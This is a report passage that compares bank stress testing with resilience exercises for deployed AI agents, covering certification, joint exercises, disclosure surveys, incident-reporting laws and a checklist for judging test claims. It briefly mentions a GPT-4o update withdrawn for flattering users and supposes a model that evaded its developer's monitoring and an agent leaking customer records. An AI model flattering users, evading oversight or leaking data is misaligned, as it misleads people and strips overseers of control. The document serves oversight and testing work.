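In the middle of the crisis, US supervisors ran a better test. They applied the same hypothetical two-year downturn to the 19 largest bank holding companies to see whether each would have enough capital left, meaning the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues (2009) explained in *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that every bank's core capital had to equal at least 6% of its assets, weighted by risk, even after the downturn. Supervisors reviewed the banks' data and assumptions and published a result for each bank.

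Ten of the 19 banks fell short by a total of $75 billion and had six months to raise the money. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, found that nine of them raised it from private investors. The Treasury supplied capital to the tenth, GMAC.

Supervisors could risk finding that banks were weak because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed to raise enough capital. Judge calls this money critical to the test's rigour. Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time, agrees that it played a big role. Some observers told GAO that without such support, publishing a weak bank's result could start a run on it.

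The tests' role in restoring confidence is hard to isolate because the government was also guaranteeing banks' funding and supporting the economy in other ways. Some critics thought the scenario was too mild. But the exercise made weak banks act within months, which their own tests had not done.

The insurer can copy part of this. Before the test begins, its board can set aside £200,000 for repairs and agree to pay handlers overtime, so a bad result will not start an argument about the budget. But no supervisor can make the insurer spend the money if it is reluctant.

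### Where the comparison with AI fails

Supervisors can compare banks by a single number, their capital, which absorbs losses from bad mortgages and bad trades alike. AI resilience has no agreed measure of this kind. An insurer may take 100 minutes to stop its agent and catch 55% of seeded errors, but nobody can combine those figures into a score. Strength in one area also does not make up for weakness in another. For example, hiring more handlers will not help if a fraudster has the agent's password.

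A deep recession hurts every bank, so supervisors can test them all against the same recession scenario. AI deployments differ too much for that. A flood of forged invoices would be a hard test for a claims agent but would be meaningless for a hospital's report summariser. An outage at a shared provider comes closest to a common scenario.

AI systems also change faster than banks do. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends testing the largest banks once a year with three-year scenarios. The insurer's provider may replace its model several times in that period, and each replacement could make the last result out of date.

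AI deployers have one advantage over banks because they can test a real failure. An insurer can switch off its agent one night and time the recovery, but a bank can only calculate what a recession would do to it.

### Arrangements in between

A company can give up control of part of a test without inviting a regulator.

| Arrangement | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outside facilitator or red team | Staff who avoid embarrassing their managers | The company chooses the scope and may hold back the report |
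| Scenario and pass mark fixed in advance by someone else | Easy scenarios and shifting standards | The company may prepare for that scenario only |
| Sharing within an industry body | Firms that repeat one another's mistakes | The public sees little |
| Private standard or insurer's requirement | Failure without consequences | The certifier may profit from a pass |
| Joint exercise with authorities | Failures that spread between firms | Outsiders may still see no results for individual firms |

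Outside testers are most useful if they can publish what they find. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed AI companies about this for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI replied that testers may publish freely about models it has released, but need its approval to publish results from pre-release tests. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the final say over what their own safety reports include from outside tests. Company review need not distort a report. According to OpenAI, the evaluation organisation METR published its findings after such a review and noted that the review had not changed its conclusions.

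Fixing the scenario in advance takes little effort. A trade association could write ten scenarios with pass marks and draw one on the morning of the exercise. The insurer could then neither choose an easy scenario nor know which one to rehearse, which would address the gaming Barr describes. If the association also registers every exercise before it starts, members cannot leave out the ones they fail without anyone noticing.

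Members of an industry body need common labels to compare what went wrong. In a submission to the international Financial Stability Board, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposes classifying AI incidents by the source of the failure, how long it took to detect, the suppliers involved and the control that limited the loss. If ten insurers used these labels, they might notice that six of their failures began with the same supplier.

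AIUC, a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, launched a private standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. To earn a certificate, a company submits its agent to an audit and to thousands of simulated attacks every quarter, according to LRQA, an assurance firm that works with AIUC. BSI, the British standards company, is one of the auditors. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that include written plans for AI failures, each with a named owner, and outside tests at least every three months to check whether an agent can misuse its tools.

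Cheaper insurance would give a company a financial reason to fix what a test finds, a reason most self-run tests don't provide. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that certified agents could get better insurance terms, just as cars with airbags do.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before 2008. Zeltser adds that the company seeking the certificate chooses both its auditor and which agent to certify. AIUC's founders answer that they would bear the losses if certified agents failed. Their answer holds only for losses the insurance covers. If a policy covers wrong payments but not the distress of customers who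 wait a week for their money, AIUC has little financial reason to test how fast the service recovers.

In 2025 Denmark's central bank and financial supervisor ran a joint test with 11 financial organisations, including Danske Bank, Nordea and several companies that run banks' computer systems. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* (2026) describes a scenario in which attackers had gradually altered securities-trading data for weeks before anyone noticed, so the backups might also be wrong. The participants helped write the scenario, then worked through it over an extended period in written discussions and live sessions.

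Most contingency plans depend on the rest of the sector working normally, which it did not in this exercise. Participants struggled to run their own emergency response while contributing to the joint one. No firm could restore the data alone, because each held only part of it. The firms also had to weigh reopening quickly against making sure the data were right, and they were not all ready at the same time. The authorities and firms have since begun work on a joint playbook, coordinated public statements and wider joint planning.

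An insurer could not have learned this by itself. However, seven participants received individual reports, while the public report gives only shared lessons, so it does not help customers decide which bank to trust. The exercise also took a lot of staff time, so firms still need to run their own tests between exercises. The Systemic Risk Centre likewise recommends that banks and supervisors both run tests at the same time.

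### What AI companies disclose about emergency drills

The *AI Safety Index* also asked AI companies how they prepare for emergencies. The survey listed five measures:

- a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to tighten safeguards quickly
- at least one full live drill in the past 12 months
- a written plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock rota
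- 24-hour contacts with government agencies

Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai ticked all five boxes. OpenAI answered in its own words, saying that it has response plans and staff on call, and that in 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. It did not mention a drill. Anthropic linked to its policies. The published survey contains no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

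These are the companies' own statements. Z.ai gave no scenario, date or recovery time for its drill. The index's seven outside reviewers gave the company a D− overall and an F for risk assessment, so its ticks are weak evidence that it is well prepared. OpenAI may hold drills despite its silence, since it told Axios in October about its preparedness exercises. Its withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is better evidence than a tick because it happened in real use, but it does not show how quickly staff could act at night.

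### Laws that still apply

Even when no regulator attends a test, the law may require a company to report what the test uncovers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation.

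Suppose engineers at the insurer's provider search old logs during an exercise and discover that a model evaded their monitoring in real use a month ago. California's definition of an incident covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The provider must therefore quickly determine whether the test caused the behaviour or only revealed it. If its lawyers first learn of the discovery from an after-action report a week later, the provider could miss New York's deadline.

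These laws apply to the provider, not the insurer, but the insurer has its own duties. If testers find that the agent has been emailing customers' records to strangers, data protection law may require the insurer to report it.

Illinois will go further from 2028 by requiring large AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such rule in any US state, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company may find it harder to hide an exercise that went badly if an auditor can ask for the record, though an audit doesn't have to include an exercise.

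Fear of lawsuits gives companies another reason for secrecy. Legal privilege protects confidential communication between lawyers and their clients. If the insurer's lawyers commission the after-action report to give legal advice, a court may let the insurer withhold it from people who sue. The protection can weaken if the report circulates widely, so lawyers tend to limit who reads it. The night engineer may then never learn why payments continued after she pressed the button, and other insurers won't either.

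One compromise is to write two documents. The register of findings and repairs goes to everyone who needs it, and the lawyers' assessment of who might be liable stays confidential. The insurer accepts that a court may read the register. What can stay confidential depends on the country, so the insurer should get legal advice before the exercise.

### A checklist for outsiders

Suppose the invented insurer announces that its claims agent passed a severe stress test, resisting all 300 attacks, and that staff restored payments in three hours. A customer, investor or journalist could ask ten questions. The first four matter most, because the answers to the other six are hard to interpret without them.

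1. What exactly did the insurer test? The announcement should name the model version, the agent's tools, its payment limit and its suppliers. Zeltser warns that a certificate for "the agent", without such details, usually does not cover what the buyer will use.
2. Who chose the scenario and the pass mark, and when? If the head of claims set the pass mark after a trial run, the pass means little.
3. How does the scenario compare with real events? A one-hour outage is mild beside the 14-hour cloud failure of 2025.
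4. How many exercises did the insurer hold that year, and has it reported them all?
5. What went wrong? In the US tests of 2009, more than half the banks fell short. If nothing failed, the test was probably too easy or the report is incomplete.
6. Who carried out the attacks, for how long, and could they adapt? Repeats of the same few forms count for less than 300 different attempts.
7. Did staff restore payments or only describe how they would? "Restored" might also mean 500 urgent claims a day and not all 4,000.
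8. Which other companies did the insurer assume would be working normally? If its rivals rely on the same standby provider, three hours may be optimistic.
9. Who paid the testers, and could they publish without the insurer's approval?
10. What has the insurer repaired, who retested it, and has the model changed since?
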